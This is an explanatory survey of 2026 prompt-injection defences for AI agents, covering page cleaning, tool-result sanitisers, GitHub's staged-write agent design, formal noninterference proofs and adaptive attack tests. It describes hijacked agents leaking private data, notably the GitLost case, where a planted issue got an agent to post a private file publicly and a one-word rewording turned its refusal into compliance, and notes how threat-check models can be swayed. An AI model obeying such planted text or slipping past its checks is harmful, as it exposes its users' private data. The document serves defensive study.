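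Defaults vary for developers who build their own agents. OpenAI's search tool uses the live web unless the developer sets `external_web_access` to false. OpenAI notes that the older preview version ignores this setting, so a developer who hasn't switched versions may believe that an agent is offline when it isn't. OpenAI's *Web search* tool for its newer agents service also searches the live web by default. Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, instead serves both searches and pages from Amazon's own store by default and has a separate permission for live access.

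### Removing hidden text from pages

A system that stores pages can clean them before any model reads them. Scripts, comments and metadata (information about the page, such as its description for search engines) are fairly easy to remove because the page's code labels them. But some pages use scripts to load their main text, so the crawler has to run those scripts before it stores the page, or the copy will lack that text.

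Hidden text is harder to identify. *PhantomLint* (2025) notes that an author can give text the same colour as the background, cover it with an image, place it far outside the visible page or make it fully transparent. The paper argues that a detector should not depend on which method was used, because there are so many.

A cleaner can load the page in a browser and keep only the text a visitor would see. *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025) gave models both this text and the full source code of each test page. But browsers' built-in functions for extracting visible text can return white text on a white background. To catch it, the cleaner has to check the colours or compare the extracted text with a screenshot of the page.

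Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, measured how much cleaning helps. They built 6,200 pages in the style of social media, with planted instructions in five kinds of places, and had open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answer questions from them. The models' standing instructions already told them not to obey anything in the pages. The table gives the share of questions for which the model obeyed anyway:

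| Where the instruction was | No cleaning | HTML cleaning | Character cleaning | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden passages | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text placed off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Text with invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
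| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

HTML cleaning removes hidden passages and risky parts of the page's code. Character cleaning removes invisible characters and replaces some lookalike letters. Each helped mostly against the tricks it targets, and neither did much against attacks in the labels that websites provide for screen readers.

The last column includes a third defence, which makes the model cite a passage for every sentence of its answer. The better of the two cleaning methods in each row averages about 10%, so the citation rule probably accounts for much of the remaining fall to 4.7%.

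On 2,350 real pages from blogs, product manuals and forums, attacks that testers had adapted succeeded 28.9% of the time without defences, 15.8% with HTML cleaning and 5.4% with all the defences combined. Guo and Wei did not test an attacker who knew the full set-up. HTML cleaning added only 3.1% to the processing time, and the two cleaning steps together reduced the share of questions the models could answer by only about two percentage points.

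Almost half of the attacks that still worked used ordinary visible text. A cleaner that removes only what people cannot see leaves such text in place.

### Removing instructions from visible text

*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) removes instructions to an AI from tool results, whether or not they are visible. A small model is trained to mark each token that belongs to such an instruction, and the software deletes the marked tokens before the agent reads the rest. The small model only labels text, so it can't follow an attacker's instructions, but an attacker can still try to make it mislabel something.

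On AgentDojo, the best version reduced the attack success rate from 34.7% to 3.5% with GPT-4o, from 5.0% to 0.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 16.0% to 0.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. Das and colleagues trained a comparable model to find attacks instead of instructions in general, and it reduced the attack success rate with GPT-4o only to 21.9%.

Das and colleagues deliberately keep instructions addressed to people, because an email that asks its reader to pay a bill is normal. This could let through attacks like EchoLeak, whose author worded the planted email as a request to its human recipient. The figures also come from AgentDojo's standard attack, not an adaptive one.

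A cleaner can also be a full language model. Bhagwatkar and colleagues gave one the user's task and had it rewrite every tool result without the suspicious parts. With GPT-4o, this reduced AgentDojo's attack success rate from 57.7% to 0%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 83% to 74%. They then tested stronger attacks on the Slack tasks. Seven templates that disguised the instruction as harmless metadata succeeded in 12.5% of cases. A model that knew about the defence and revised its texts over ten rounds succeeded in another 17.5%, bringing the total to 30%. Unlike the small tagger, this cleaner can follow instructions, and it reads the hostile text unfiltered.

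In *SPILLWAY* (November 2026), Lim, Chang and Lee use fixed rules and assume that some hostile text will get past them. The rules delete forged conversation markers and passages that tell the agent what to do. They also delete claims that a payee's bank account has changed, along with the new account number. This would stop a common fraud, but it would also delete honest notices from suppliers that have changed banks.

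SPILLWAY then checks the destination of each action. The user must have named the recipient or account, or a tool must have returned it in a dedicated field, such as an email's sender, not just in running text. A few fixed rules allow exceptions. If the check refuses a call, a separate model can sometimes approve it, but not if the destination appears in text that the cleaner removed. In a test without the cleaner, the separate model approved a payment to the attacker's account when the user had asked only to pay a bill.

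No standard AgentDojo attack succeeded against SPILLWAY with any of three models. The cleaning rules include that attack's wording, so the result is weak evidence that the cleaner alone works. The destination check is less sensitive to wording, and attacks from a trained attacker that received no feedback from SPILLWAY succeeded 0.6% of the time on average.

The check's main guarantee assumes that the attacker can write only running text. It doesn't cover a stranger who emails the café owner from an address passed off as Dana's, because the stranger also fills in the sender field. Lim and colleagues also exclude false content sent to the right person, so an email to the real Dana could still give C's price as £9 a kilo.

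## 2026: agents that may read freely but whose writes are held for inspection

SPILLWAY checks each action when the agent requests it, but a system can also wait to check until the agent has finished. The agent reads what it needs and records every proposed change in a file. After it stops, a separate program with its own permissions checks the file and makes the changes that pass. A hijacked agent can still propose anything, but it can't publish, send or delete anything by itself.

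The checker receives all the proposals together, so it can reject the whole set before any change is made, whereas a check on an agent's tenth action cannot undo the first nine. The drawback is that the agent never sees the effect of a change. This is acceptable for a reply to a bug report, but not for an order from supplier C, where each form appears only after the previous one has been accepted.

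GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and discussing code, uses staged writes of this kind in GitHub Agentic Workflows, which it released in preview in February 2026. According to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026), the product became available for every repository on github.com on 28 October.

### What GitHub's agent can reach

A repository is a project's collection of files, and it can be public or private. In a public repository, outsiders can report a problem by opening an issue, which is a page with a title, a description and comments. GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, runs programs in response to events such as a new issue. Agentic Workflows adds an agent to this service. The repository's owner describes a task in plain English and lists the agent's permissions, and a compiler turns both into a fixed sequence of stages.

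Agents in automated pipelines easily meet all three of Willison's conditions for theft. *GitInject* (2026) points out that these agents read issues from anonymous users while holding an access key to the repository, and can post comments that others see. In an early case from May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner planted instructions in a public issue, and an agent connected to GitHub's official tools leaked information from its user's private repositories (Willison, *GitHub MCP Exploited*).

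Programs in an ordinary GitHub Actions run share one virtual machine and can read each other's access keys. In GitHub's *Under the hood*, a March 2026 account of the new design, the company assumes that the agent will try to read and change things it should not, and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use. The design therefore divides the machine:

- The agent runs in its own container, which holds no passwords or access keys.
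- A firewall in a separate container lets the agent contact only domains on an allow-list.
- Another container holds the key for the language model and forwards the agent's requests to it.
- A gateway holds the keys for GitHub and other tools. When the agent needs an issue or a file, the gateway fetches it.

A hijacked agent cannot steal a key it never sees, but it can still use it indirectly. GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns that any program in the agent's container may be able to use the model through the forwarding container. The agent can also ask the gateway for any file that the gateway's key can open.

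Coding agents also need compilers and other software installed on the machine. GitHub gives the agent a read-only view of the machine's files and covers selected folders with empty ones, so the agent finds the software but not the secrets.

The agent has only read access to GitHub itself. By default, the compiler rejects a workflow that gives the agent permission to write. Owners can still weaken the design. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections don't cover direct write permissions or jobs that an owner adds to the workflow.

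### One comment from reading to publication

Suppose the café owner keeps the code for the café's ordering page in a public repository. A customer opens an issue because the page shows the wrong price for a bag of beans, and a workflow lets the agent answer with one comment.

1. Ordinary code checks that the workflow has not expired and that whoever triggered it had permission to do so.
2. Ordinary code cleans the issue's text. It replaces web addresses outside the approved domains with "(redacted)" and converts lookalike characters to standard ones. It also turns HTML tags into plain text. A hidden HTML comment therefore loses its special marks, but its words stay in the text.
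3. The agent reads the issue and looks up the page's code through the gateway. The gateway can withhold content from authors below a chosen level of trust.
4. The agent writes its reply and calls a tool for adding comments. The tool checks that the request has the right form and saves it in a file. Nothing appears on GitHub yet.
5. After the agent has finished, ordinary code searches the saved files for the workflow's secrets and masks them.
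6. A model receives the proposed comment and the workflow's original instructions. It looks for signs of prompt injection, leaked credentials and malicious code changes. If it reports any of these, or if the check fails to run, the workflow publishes nothing.
7. A separate job, which may write to issues but not change code, takes the file. Its code enforces the owner's limits on the type and number of changes, removes unapproved addresses and posts the comment.

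Only the threat check relies on a model, apart from the agent's own judgment about what to write. The other checks are fixed rules.

These rules cover little. The masking step looks only for exact copies of secrets named in the workflow's settings, so it would miss an encoded copy or a password that someone wrote in an ordinary file. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) describes other scans for text that resembles a credential, but acknowledges that they may miss new formats and disguised credentials.

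The address filter uses the same list of domains as the firewall, plus GitHub's own. If the owner approves a site so that the agent can download software from it, the filter also allows links to that site in the agent's comments.

Limits on the type and number of writes prevent a hijacked agent from opening hundreds of issues and can also reduce how much one run can leak. For example, an owner might allow the agent to attach one of eight labels to an issue but not to write a comment. The choice of label carries at most three bits, though an attacker who can open many issues could collect three bits from each.

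By default, the threat check uses the same AI model as the agent, with different instructions (GitHub's *Threat Detection*). It also reads the agent's output, so an attacker who hijacks the agent may be able to influence the check too. Owners can add their own instructions or conventional security scanners, or turn the check off.

### GitLost: a private file in a public comment

Noma Security, the company that found ForcedLeak, published an attack on this product in July 2026. Its research lead, Sasi Levi, tested a workflow that

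- started when someone assigned an issue in a public repository,
- read the issue's title and description,
- could post a comment in reply, and
- could read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

Private repositories are not accessible by default, and GitHub requires their owners to set up additional authentication. One way is a personal access token, a key that users create by hand and that gives access to the repositories they select.

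Levi's *GitLost* describes an issue that looked like a sales executive's notes after a customer meeting. One question in it asked for the contents of a file in a private repository. After the issue was assigned, the agent fetched the file and posted its contents in a public comment. The attacker needed no programming skill and no access to the organisation's private repositories.

The file was a short test document in Noma's own repository, so nobody lost anything valuable. But the agent could have published any file its key allowed it to read. If the café owner kept the rival quotes in a private repository and gave the workflow access to it, supplier C could obtain A's quote of £880 by opening an issue about the ordering page.

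mcp.directory's *GitLost* reproduces the workflow's settings, which look cautious. They gave the agent read-only permissions and allowed comments as the only kind of write. The table compares the design's layers with what happened in the test.

| Layer | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| Container and firewall | Blocked unapproved websites, but the attack did not need one |
| Keys in other containers | Hid the key from the agent, but the gateway used it to fetch the private file |
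| Read-only access | Kept the agent from changing the private file, but not from reading it |
| Filter by author | Did not keep the issue from the agent |
| Limits on type and number | Permitted one comment, which was enough |
| Removal of secrets and addresses | Found nothing to remove, because the file contained neither |
| Threat check | Did not block the comment |

It isn't clear why the author filter did not help. The gateway applies it when the agent fetches content with a tool, so it may not cover the text of the issue that starts the workflow. Noma ran the test in its own repositories, so the filter may also have treated the issue's author as trusted.

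The accounts also disagree about which safeguard the change in wording bypassed. Levi tried many variations and found that putting "Additionally" before the request made the model comply instead of refusing. mcp.directory takes this to mean that the word defeated the threat check. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the earlier refusals to GitHub Copilot's own safeguards, although the published settings name Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. Levi's description fits a refusal by the agent better than a rejection by a separate checker.

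The threat check was poorly suited to catching this leak in any case. Its test for leaked secrets covers passwords, access keys and similar credentials, not ordinary private documents. It also reads only the saved files and cannot look up a repository, so it may have been unable to tell that the quoted document was private. It could still have reported prompt injection, but the request looked like another question from a colleague.

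### A flaw or a misconfiguration

Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing it. It proposed a note in GitHub's documentation warning teams about sharing access keys between repositories. When The Next Web published *‘GitLost’*, GitHub had not added the note or answered questions from The Register, a technology news site. mcp.directory found no change to the code either.

According to mcp.directory, several programmers objected that Noma had created the danger itself by making a key that opened private repositories and giving it to an agent that answers strangers. GitHub's documentation already advised owners to give a workflow access to as few repositories as possible. One commenter compared the test to running strangers' code on a machine that holds secrets, which would be the owner's mistake, not GitHub's.

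mcp.directory replies that a demonstration has to set up the conditions it is meant to test, and that some organisations have probably connected a similarly broad key because one key is more convenient than many. For Levi, the underlying problem is that the agent's permissions cover many repositories while its input comes from a public one (*GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*). The consultant Vijendra Malhotra went further and argued that "the private repo was never a security boundary", because it had worked only while every reader was an employee (InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026)).

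As critics say, the default settings would not have exposed the file, and the fixed limits on writing worked as configured. But none of the checks compared what the agent had read with who would see its comment, even though GitHub built staged writes for an agent that it assumes an attacker may control. GitHub's specification from May lists five main threats, including leaked credentials and writes to the wrong repository, but not private text in a permitted comment.

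Access to several repositories is not unusual either. When the product entered public preview in June, GitHub (2026) quoted a customer who praised it for making changes across multiple repositories. Noma's test cannot show how many organisations combine such access with public issues and public replies.

Some later changes could reduce the risk. The October release added enclaves, which are meant to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories, and an option to run agents in very small virtual machines, which separate programs more strictly than containers do. Rojas does not connect these changes with GitLost. The virtual machines would not have stopped GitLost, because the agent never broke out of its container.

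Owners can also require a person to approve writes before they happen. The reviewer sees the finished comment, which is more informative than a request for permission to use a tool. But the reviewer would still have to recognise that a harmless-looking paragraph came from a private file.

### Matching what the agent reads to who will read the answer

The attacks on Copilot and Superhuman needed an image or a link because only the user could see the assistant's reply. An attacker can read a comment on a public issue directly, so a leak there needs no suspicious address, and the job that posts the comment is one the owner authorised to do so. Other published files can leak data in the same way. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports a leak that affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records. A filter that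 searches text for known secrets would miss a secret shown in a screenshot.

Software could compare each comment with the private files the agent had opened and block copied passages. This check would have caught Noma's test, but a hijacked agent could evade it by translating or summarising a file.

A stronger rule would depend on who can read the comment. In a public comment, the agent could use only public material. An owner can apply this rule in advance by giving the workflow an access token that cannot read private repositories. The agent then has nothing private to reveal, even if malicious text in the issue changes what it writes.

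A more flexible system would let the agent read private repositories and would record which ones it opened. After the agent opened one, the system would refuse all public writes from that run but could still allow a note inside the private repository. This applies a FIDES-style confidentiality label to the whole run. Staging helps because the public writes are still in the file when the system decides. If the agent could post immediately, it might publish a comment between two private reads.

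Either version of the rule blocks some useful answers. For example, if the wrong price on the café's ordering page came from a private price list, the agent could explain the mistake to the owner, but a person would have to decide what to tell the customer.

In its March account, GitHub announced two kinds of controls. One depends on whether a repository is public or private and could support an audience rule. The other uses the role of a text's author to restrict whose text can influence the agent.

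### Restricting whose content the agent sees

GitHub's author filter has four levels, from "merged", the strictest, through "approved" and "unapproved" to "none", the most permissive. In public repositories, the default is "approved", which limits the agent to content from the repository's owners, members and collaborators. The gateway removes everything else before it reaches the model. Owners can also block particular users, and trusted reviewers can admit a single item by labelling it.

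This fixed rule also hides the bug reports that many workflows exist to answer. At the default level, an agent searching the café's issues would not see the customer's report about the beans. The owner could lower the level for every stranger, including supplier C, or have someone read and label each report first.

A trusted author can also pass on hostile text. An employee who copies a customer's email into an issue may include a planted instruction, and the filter would treat the text according to the employee's role. Notes that agents keep between runs create a related weakness, because an agent that read a stranger's issue could leave false information for a more trusted run. GitHub's specification therefore stores notes from each trust level separately.

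In the Hacker News discussion of GitLost, one commenter proposed that an agent should never have permissions that its user lacks. This resembles the rule David C passed on, which reduces a model's privileges to those of the party whose text it reads. The commenter's proposal would have stopped an outsider from reaching Noma's private file. It would not stop an employee who is allowed to read the file from accidentally asking for private information in a public issue. A rule based on the audience would catch that mistake.

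### Chrome's readable and writable sites

In December 2025 Google described a related separation for the agent in its Chrome browser. For each task, the browser keeps one set of sites that the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type. The model receives no content from other sites, even if a permitted page displays it in a frame. The agent can propose more sites, but a separate component has to approve them. That component receives no untrusted web content, so planted text cannot reach it directly.

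For the supplier comparison, the browser could let the agent read the three suppliers' websites but write only in the owner's webmail. The paragraph on C's page might still get the agent to try to enter A's and B's quotes in a form on C's site, but the browser would block the typing.

In Google's design, a second model checks whether an action serves the user's request before the browser carries it out. Holding writes until the end of the task would stop a browser agent at the first form, because it usually has to submit one page to see the next. The second model sees a description of the proposed action but not the raw page. GitHub's threat check reads the complete comment, which gives it more to examine but leaves it more exposed to text that an attacker has influenced. Chrome also asks the user before some sensitive steps, such as purchases.

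The two sets of sites limit where a hijacked agent can act, but not what it can write there. If the owner asks the agent to order five kilos from C, C's website has to be writable. The agent could then type A's quote into the order form's box for delivery notes, and C would receive it along with a genuine order.

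## 2026: proofs and adaptive tests of the separated designs

Chrome's agent can leak a quote through an order form even if the browser enforces its two lists of sites perfectly. Testers find such leaks one at a time, and many failed attacks don't guarantee that the next one will fail. A proof can rule out a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has thought of, but it covers only a mathematical description of the system. Its guarantee applies to a real product only as far as the product matches that description.

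### Noninterference

The classic guarantee is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982. A system has this property if changing its secret inputs never changes what an attacker observes.

To check it, compare two runs that differ only in the secrets. Supplier A's quote might be £880 in one run and £920 in the other, while C's website, hostile paragraph included, stays the same. C's server must log the same requests both times. If Obs(*s*, *a*) is what the attacker sees when the secrets are *s* and the attacker supplies the content *a*, then

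Obs(*s*₁, *a*) = Obs(*s*₂, *a*) for all *s*₁, *s*₂ and *a*.

This also covers side channels, such as a visit to C's special offers that depends on A's quote. A counterpart to the property protects actions by requiring that changes to untrusted inputs never change trusted results.

A useful assistant has to break both rules. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives the example of an assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with the user's free times. Its replies depend on a private calendar, as the user intended. An assistant that pays a bill has to take the amount from a file that someone else wrote. The usual remedy is a release policy that lists the permitted exceptions, but somebody has to write one for each task.

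### LLMbda: a language in which every agent has the guarantee

In February 2026 Garby and colleagues introduced LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and proved that every program written in it satisfies a form of noninterference. LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language whose programs consist of functions, with commands that send a prompt to a model, receive its reply, clear the conversation, and make a temporary copy of it.

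In LLMbda, every value has a label, as in CaMeL. The conversation also has a label, which covers everything the program has sent in it. A model's reply takes on the conversation's label, and if the reply is code, the code runs under that label. A hijacked model can write any program, but the program's results keep the label of the text that influenced them. CaMeL always splits the work between two models, whereas LLMbda lets a developer isolate a hostile page where necessary by copying and clearing the conversation before the model reads the page.

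By the theorem, if two starting situations differ only in data an observer may not see, the observer cannot tell the results apart, except possibly by whether the program finishes. Because a model's replies are random, the theorem compares probabilities. If the program always finishes, each visible outcome is exactly as likely in both situations. If it sometimes fails to finish, the gap between the two sets of probabilities (half the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes) is at most the average of the two situations' chances of not finishing. If those chances are 2% and 4%, the gap is at most 3%.

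Garby and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each step. They also used Lean to write the software that runs LLMbda programs, so the proof applies to the software that calls the model. Developers still have to label each source correctly and put checks in every sensitive tool. The theory also treats all data sources as part of the program, but a real agent reads websites and mailboxes outside it.

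### Three gaps in CaMeL's tracking

CaMeL has no comparable proof, and Garby and colleagues found three places where its labels go missing. The first involves a branch that the program doesn't take. In the café owner's case, it could look like this:

```
visit = True
low   = True
if quote_a > 900:  low = False
if low:            visit = False
if visit:          fetch(offers_c)
```

Suppose A quoted £920. The program changes `low`, and CaMeL labels it private because the change depended on the quote. The second condition then fails, so the program never changes `visit`, which stays True and public. CaMeL therefore allows the fetch. If A quoted £880, the program sets `visit` to False and fetches nothing. C can tell from its log whether the quote was above £900.

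CaMeL labels a variable when the program assigns it a value, so it cannot label an assignment that never runs. Fenton described this flaw in 1974. LLMbda deals with it by stopping a program that tries to change public state after a decision based on a secret. Stopping the program can still reveal one bit, which the theorem permits.

The second gap is in the loop that runs a new program after a failed attempt. This loop is ordinary Python code outside CaMeL's tracked interpreter. Whether a policy blocked the attempt can depend on a secret, so each retry can leak another bit. The third gap is that when a program inserts an untrusted value into text, the result counts as trusted.

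Nobody used these gaps to attack a product. The first requires an unusually structured program, which the privileged model writes before it reads any hostile text. The third looks like an ordinary bug that a few lines of code could fix, but it could defeat a policy that depends on the missing label.

### How much of the protection comes from the labels

The LLMbda paper also introduces an agent, Randori, and evaluates it three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. Randori first tests and revises its program on invented data until it works, so errors caused by real data cannot influence the next version.

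Its programs can also "endorse" a value, which means relabelling untrusted data as trusted. The model decides where to do this before it reads any outside text. Without endorsement, a program could not pay a bill using details from a file. A second theorem guarantees that endorsement cannot leak secrets, but endorsement can still let a bad payment through.

| Agent | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 |
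|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Randori without endorsement | not tested | 54.2% |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% |

With only 16 tasks, the test has margins of error of around 20 percentage points, too wide to rank Randori against CaMeL without policies. Attacks on Randori succeeded in two of 1,296 runs across three models. Both times, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Labels could not prevent this because they do not show whether a bill is genuine.

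Most of the other attacks were unlikely to succeed against any agent that plans before reading. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool that a normal plan for the task would never include. In the other 47, CaMeL resisted the attack in at least 138 of 141 runs on each model, even with its policies off. Near-perfect scores against AgentDojo's fixed attacks are therefore weak evidence that the labels themselves protect the agent.

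Two attacks on CaMeL without policies succeeded even though they belonged to the 97. The user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the privileged model wrote a program that matched each possible instruction to a tool. The program was complete before the agent opened the file, as CaMeL requires, but it let whoever wrote the file choose the tools.

### Relative security

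In November 2026, Dongol proposed a different definition that does not need a release policy for each task. It compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that runs the same plan under the same checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if hijacking it reveals only what an attacker could have learned from the reference agent.

More exactly, a leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker supplies the same content but observes different things because the secrets differ. For each leak of the real agent, the reference agent must have a leak between the same two secrets, though the attacker may supply different content to produce it. In the calendar example, a stranger's email might contain planted text that makes the assistant send the user's free times. The agent still meets the definition, because a genuine meeting request would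 have revealed them too. If the planted text also makes the assistant send a password reset code, the agent fails, because no meeting request would have produced the code.

Suppose an assistant tells any supplier whether its guess at A's quote is right. A supplier can tell any two possible quotes apart by guessing one of them, so a hijack that reveals the exact quote leaks nothing extra under this definition, though it could spare C hundreds of guesses. Dongol gives a stricter version that rules out this hijack. An agent that refuses every call is also relatively secure, so usefulness needs a separate test.

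Dongol's main theorem is that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if it loses every tool planted text could misuse as soon as it first reads untrusted content, and never gets those tools back. The café owner's assistant would lose its email tool when it opened C's page, so the owner would have to send the table to Dana. An agent that repeats a task may get its tools back in a fresh session, but it has to treat stored memories as untrusted, because otherwise an instruction planted earlier could take effect.

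The theorem assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single call and that the model does not look at a secret to decide when to obey. It does not cover timing or tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs.

### Verdicts on particular defences

Dongol proved or refuted relative security for 25 small example agents and checked the results with Isabelle, another proof verifier. These are some of them:

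| Defence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marking untrusted text | Leaks | A model may ignore the marks |
| User approves the next use of a tool | Leaks | A planted call can use the approval first |
| User approves an exact message | Secure, except for timing | A planted call can send only that message, but perhaps earlier |
| Limit of one message, with the planned one sent after reading | Leaks | A planted call can go first |
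| Limit of one message, with the planned one sent before reading | Secure | No message is left for the attacker |
| Allow-list of addresses | Secure against two modelled attacks, leaks under a third | Whether a request goes out can depend on a secret |
| Two models without labels | Leaks | The quarantined model can quote private notes in its answer |
| Two models with CaMeL-style labels | Secure, but refuses the honest reply too | Any answer based on the notes counts as private |
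| The same, with a plan that branches on the answer | Leaks | The choice between two harmless messages reveals something |

The second and third rows matter for any product that asks its user for permission. If the user approves only "send an email", a hijacked agent can substitute another email. Approving a particular recipient and text prevents this. The labelled two-model design still leaks if error messages show the attacker the contents of refused requests.

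These verdicts apply to models of the defences, often with a single plan, not to any product's code. The last row describes CaMeL's normal mode. Dongol left CaMeL's strict mode, which also labels conditions, for later work. The verdict on marking assumes the worst possible language model, but the same agent is secure if its language model always respects the marks.

Many agents are outside the definition. FIDES and Progent let the model choose each call as it goes, so they have no fixed plan and no reference agent to compare them with. Relative security also does not cover attacks that leak nothing, such as deleting B's email.

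### One adaptive attack on Progent

Proofs do not yet cover Progent, so confidence in it has to come from tests. Narisetty and colleagues retested it in June 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that both acted as the agent and wrote Progent's rules. They used the first eight user tasks in three of AgentDojo's settings with every attacker goal, and ran the test three times. They left out the travel tasks because the model got stuck in long loops.

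Their adaptive attack was a single handwritten template. It presented the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, so that the model updating the rules might permit it.

| Attack success rate | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office suite | 0% | 0% | 0% |
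| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording was less effective on the agent itself. If so, the 2.6% may be due as much to a weak attack as to a good defence.

The test shows that Progent stops many prewritten attacks even with a weak model. It shows little about how Progent would hold up against a determined attacker, because it used one template for every case, whereas Nasr and colleagues kept revising their attacks after each failure. The test also didn't include attacks that use only permitted actions. The office tasks don't measure the defence's effect, because the model ignored the planted text there even without the defence.

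Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to the model. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds tools of this kind.

### INFUSE: similar rules for an agent with a command line

In October, *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested simplified versions of CaMeL and Progent on command-line agents. Each agent typed one command at a time in an isolated container, where it could edit files, install software and contact servers. The full benchmark has 40 tasks and 56 attacks. The researchers tested the two defences on 200 task-attack combinations for each of five models.

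The adapted version of Progent used rules for commands instead of for tool calls. The adapted version of CaMeL derived a policy from the user's request, froze it before the agent read anything, and checked each command against it. Both versions replaced a forbidden command with a harmless placeholder.

| Attack success rate | No defence | CaMeL-style check | Progent-style check |
|---|---|---|---|
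| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% |

Nine of the ten changes are too small to distinguish from chance, and the tenth is an increase. The Progent-style check also cut the share of completed tasks by 64 to 75% on three of the four models where the researchers measured it.

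It is odd that a check that can only block commands would help an attacker, but the scoring may explain part of this. The language model GPT-4o-mini read each transcript and was told to count an agent as compromised if it followed planted instructions even partially. It may therefore have counted commands that the check then blocked.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested only part of CaMeL. Their version doesn't require the model to complete a program before reading, and it has no quarantined model or labels that follow each value through an interpreter. The agent reads everything and then chooses its next command. A permitted command can also do many things. For example, an agent allowed to run Python can write a program that uploads a file. The result suggests that adding one of CaMeL's checks to an ordinary coding agent may not provide CaMeL's protection.

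Meta-SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama trained to ignore instructions in data, did better. On 400 combinations, it lowered the attack success rate from 25.8% to 11.5% at 8 billion parameters and from 29.6% to 7.8% at 70 billion. But these attacks were not tailored to it either, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks had already beaten it.

The surrounding software also strongly affected whether attacks succeeded. When Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had succeeded in one test set-up and repeated them in the coding products Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same models and tasks, only 102 worked again. A success rate from one test set-up is therefore a poor estimate for a different product.

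### Changing tasks and computer screens

The separated designs do worst when an agent cannot plan its next step in advance, as CaMeL showed when its usefulness fell severely on AgentDyn. Narisetty and colleagues report that AgentDyn's tests of Progent and other defences also found rules that did not fit realistic tasks and blocked legitimate actions. Progent doesn't need a complete plan, so even an agent that can change course may lose much of its usefulness if its rules are written too early.

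An agent that operates a computer through its screen seems an even worse fit, because it normally looks at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2026) had a trusted model write the whole plan first, with branches for the screens that might appear. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

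Planted text could not add steps to such a plan, but an attacker could change what was on the screen so that the agent took the wrong branch. If the café owner planned for the agent to accept C's terms whenever a box with a certain title appeared, C could give that title to a box with different terms. The researchers call this attack branch steering, and preventing it requires further defences.

### Combining training with system design

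The best argument for combining rules with training is that each can help where the other is weak. Training can't guarantee that a hijacked agent won't email A's quote to a stranger, but a rule can block the email however persuasive the planted text is. But a rule that lets the agent pay bills from a file will also let it pay a false bill. In the two successful attacks on Randori, only a model or a person who noticed something wrong with the bill could have prevented the payment.

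Training an agent to resist most attacks by itself can also let it keep some tools that a stricter design would remove, provided that a mistake with those tools would be tolerable. The café owner might tolerate a wrong price in a table but would not tolerate a deleted mailbox.

Multiplying the failure rates of a trained model and the rules around it does not reliably give the combined risk. If the model obeys 8% of attacks and the rules permit 10% of harmful actions, the combined risk need not be 0.8%, because an attacker who knows the rules will attempt only permitted actions and can keep rewording the text until the model obeys. Training the model slows the attacker, but the rules alone determine the worst possible outcome.

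### Letting reading and acting alternate

In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) propose a way for an agent to read, act and read again under fixed rules. In their system, ELBA, the model writes short programs in Haskell, a language with a strict type system. A type describes the kind of value a piece of code produces and, in Haskell, the effects it may have, such as writing a file. Before each program runs, a typechecker rejects it if it breaks these rules, and the model can then try again.

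In their main example, an agent compiles a bibliography that may contain only entries from DBLP, a computer science database. The developer defines a type called `Trusted`, and only the function that fetches entries from DBLP can create values of that type. The function that writes to the bibliography accepts only `Trusted` values. The agent can sort and filter entries freely, but no program that writes an invented entry will pass the typechecker.

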